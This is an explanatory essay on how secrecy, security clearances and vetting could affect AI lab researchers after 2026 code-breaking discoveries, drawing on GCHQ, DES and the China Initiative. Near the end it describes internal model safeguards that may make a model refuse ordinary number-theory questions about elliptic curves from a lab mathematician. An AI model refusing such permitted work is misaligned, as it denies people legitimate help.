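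Secrecy can also deprive researchers of credit for their discoveries. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, devised a version of the best-known public-key cipher in 1973. The agency kept this secret until 1997, by which time the MIT researchers who had found the cipher independently were famous. The American physicists who held back papers in 1940 had more protection, because journals recorded their submission dates. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of staff who had found weaknesses in encryption and the exact dates of their discoveries. The companies could publish both later but have not said whether they will.

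### Who may be told

A person with a security clearance may discuss classified information only with others who are cleared for it and need it for their work, which may exclude the company's head of research. If an American researcher joins a classified project, he may have to stop working on a paper with a Canadian co-author without telling her why.

One of the two sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them from reading it. Labs would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff.

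Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it on its behalf. A discovery that a lab makes with its own money and staff does not obviously qualify, but a result from a joint project with NSA might. A voluntary agreement could therefore give officials a legal basis for classification that they would otherwise lack. Officials can also impose a secrecy order on a patent application, as they did with the cryptographer George Davida's in 1978, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

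The most valuable clause for researchers in a partnership agreement may be one about ownership. A lab could insist that it owns any results its staff reach without government information, and that the people who produced those results keep access to them. The NSA could reasonably object when a result depends on its secrets, and labs and officials would often disagree about which results do.

Secrecy also limits how employees can object. A cleared researcher who thinks a project is dangerous or illegal can complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but cannot lawfully take classified details to a newspaper. AI researchers, who are used to arguing about their employers' safety practices in public, would lose part of that freedom.

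### Where a researcher may work next

Most leading AI labs are based in California, which generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can leave for a rival immediately. They can't take trade secrets with them, but trade secret protection ends once the information becomes public, whereas the duty to protect classified information continues even after a leak.

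A researcher who learned from NSA that a line of attack on a cipher works might move to a lab whose staff are debating whether to try it. She could not tell them, and even an unusually confident suggestion might reveal something. Her safest course would be to avoid the subject, even though the lab may have hired her for her expertise in it. Officials could approve the exchange if the new lab had cleared staff and a government project on the same subject, but a university in Toronto would not have that option.

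Foreign researchers face added obstacles. A deemed-export license covers one employer, so a new employer must apply for its own. When a company petitions for one of the common skilled-worker visas, it must also certify whether it needs an export license to let that person see its technology. An employer that is unsure whether it needs one may choose another candidate.

A security clearance can help an American citizen's career because many defense and intelligence jobs require one. It is tied to a sponsored job, but another employer can usually reactivate it within two years after the holder leaves. A cleared partnership therefore burdens colleagues who cannot get clearances the most, while some of its benefits go to those who can.

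### How many people this could affect

No leading lab publishes its staff's nationalities. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure is a weak guide to lab staff. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which profiles top US researchers, found that about 74% had held university positions while publishing over the previous decade, and that most were late in their careers or retired. Lab employees are more likely to be mid-career. The 70% figure also includes naturalized citizens, who can get clearances, and Americans who studied abroad.

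Counts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, better represent the people labs hire. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Paulson Institute study found that 38% of top researchers at US organizations in 2022 had Chinese degrees. Some of them have probably become US citizens since then.

The newest study, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covers where top researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the study's main figures.

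| Country where top AI researchers work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |

These are shares of a world total, so the American share can fall without anyone leaving, just because China trains more researchers. Other evidence suggests that this explains much of the change. Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's conference, and found that 87 were still in the United States. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. Nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees were working in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

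Most established researchers have stayed, while more young ones never come. Security rules could contribute, but so could visa trouble and better jobs at home. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, a co-author of the 2026 study, called the shift both a push and a pull and described China's AI industry as "formidable". The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has had trouble attracting foreigners, even though it offers scientists a new visa and large grants and the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad. A Canadian who found American rules too tight would more likely go home or to Europe than to China.

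### Earlier security drives

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than stolen technology. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, carried out the survey, and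 frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer it. The researchers had no matching survey from before 2018, so they could not measure how much fear the prosecutions added.

The researchers also used affiliations on published papers to track departures. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States after beginning their careers there rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures were already rising before the initiative and rose faster after it started. The pandemic and growing Chinese research budgets fall in the same period, so the prosecutions explain only part of the increase.

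Far more researchers think about leaving than actually leave. The 100 AI researchers in the 2025 Carnegie study lived through the whole initiative, and 13 of them had left by 2025. AI may differ from other sciences because high pay at American companies may keep researchers who would otherwise leave.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are a closer comparison because they combine secret and open research. The department reviews foreign scientists before giving them access, with extra checks for citizens of countries it considers risky. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that about 40,000 foreign citizens had access in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Congress then used the defense law for fiscal year 2025 to bar most Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens from non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless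 officials granted a waiver. Vetting can coexist with a large foreign workforce, but the access figures don't measure how many good candidates never applied.

Citizenship did not protect everyone at those laboratories. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American at Los Alamos, spent nine months in solitary confinement on charges of mishandling nuclear secrets before he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts in 2000, and the judge apologized to him. Some Asian American academic groups urged scholars to boycott jobs at the laboratories. An AI lab that vetted only its foreign staff could similarly alienate citizens who share their ancestry.

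The university evidence applies only partly to AI labs. Professors feared prosecution for errors on federal grant forms, which few lab employees fill in. The June letter threatened the company with penalties and caused its staff to lose access to their tools. But lab employees can change jobs quickly. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat. This was one person's decision, but it suggests that a lab seen as hostile could lose people to an American rival long before they considered leaving the country.

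### The case for a small cleared team

Defenders of vetting reply that it can protect open research. If officials trust the few people who handle the most dangerous work, they have less reason to restrict everyone else. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson similarly recommended strict controls on narrow areas of research and openness for the rest.

Just Security applies the idea to AI labs by matching the checks to the harm an employee could do.

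| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | Travel, contacts and financial ties to countries of concern |
| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a deeper investigation and continuous checks |

Under this scheme the Canadian would keep her job if her contacts and conduct raised no concern. Chinese colleagues might still have to stay out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but they could use the model for other work. A clearance rule would exclude all of them regardless of conduct.

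California law complicates the deeper checks. An employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must tell the candidate what it covers and let them request a copy, which a counterintelligence investigator would not want. Just Security suggests a version of the pass-or-fail check that RAND's researchers described, in which the lab would receive only a recommendation. That solves the lab's disclosure problem, but an employee whom officials wrongly reject would not know what to dispute. A lab that accepted such recommendations could ask for an independent reviewer who is allowed to see the evidence.

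A small team works best when its subject is clearly defined and the rest of the company can use its results without knowing the secrets. Anthropic's nuclear filter met both conditions. The team also needs enough eligible experts to check each other's work. If only two cryptographers at a lab can get clearances, a mistake by one may go unnoticed, and the work stops if one resigns.

### When the subject spreads

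In 1974 a small team at IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard, which became the main American cipher, when it discovered a powerful attack later called differential cryptanalysis. The attack compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. The team strengthened its cipher against the attack, and after discussions with NSA, IBM kept the method secret for years. Bankers who used the standard were protected from the attack without being told about it.

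Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. By then, other designers had built ciphers without knowing about it. The attack easily broke one of these, FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT had published in 1987. In 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed that the company had known about the attack and kept it secret. The secret lasted about 16 years because few people studied ciphers in public. Keeping it protected one design but left others exposed.

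AI labs would struggle to repeat this, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the 2026 code-breaking weaknesses while testing unreleased models, not in a separate workshop. Any employee with the same model, enough computing power and a good question might find them again. The discoveries relied on mathematical skill, which labs also train into their models for science and programming.

Here are invented numbers for a lab where 40% of researchers are not US citizens, with a clearance rule that covers successively larger groups.

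| People the rule covers | Number | Non-citizens it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The cryptography team | 10 | 4 |
| Everyone who trains models in mathematics | 60 | 24 |
| Everyone who can use the unreleased model | 300 | 120 |

At the first level, the lab could probably manage with exemptions. At the third, it would lose a large part of its research staff, and the team would no longer be small. The easiest way to avoid that is to restrict the model instead of the people, as Anthropic and OpenAI are already doing with the new safeguards on their internal models. The company's model may therefore refuse to answer a lab mathematician with no connection to NSA who asks about elliptic curves, which are also central to ordinary number theory.

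Officials could limit the spread by keeping secret only a particular attack on a particular cipher, not general training methods or mathematics. They could also set an end date, since once nobody relies on a weak cipher, there is little reason to hide the attack unless it would help someone read old messages. The press accounts of NSA's draft rules describe neither such a limit nor a date when the researchers could publish.
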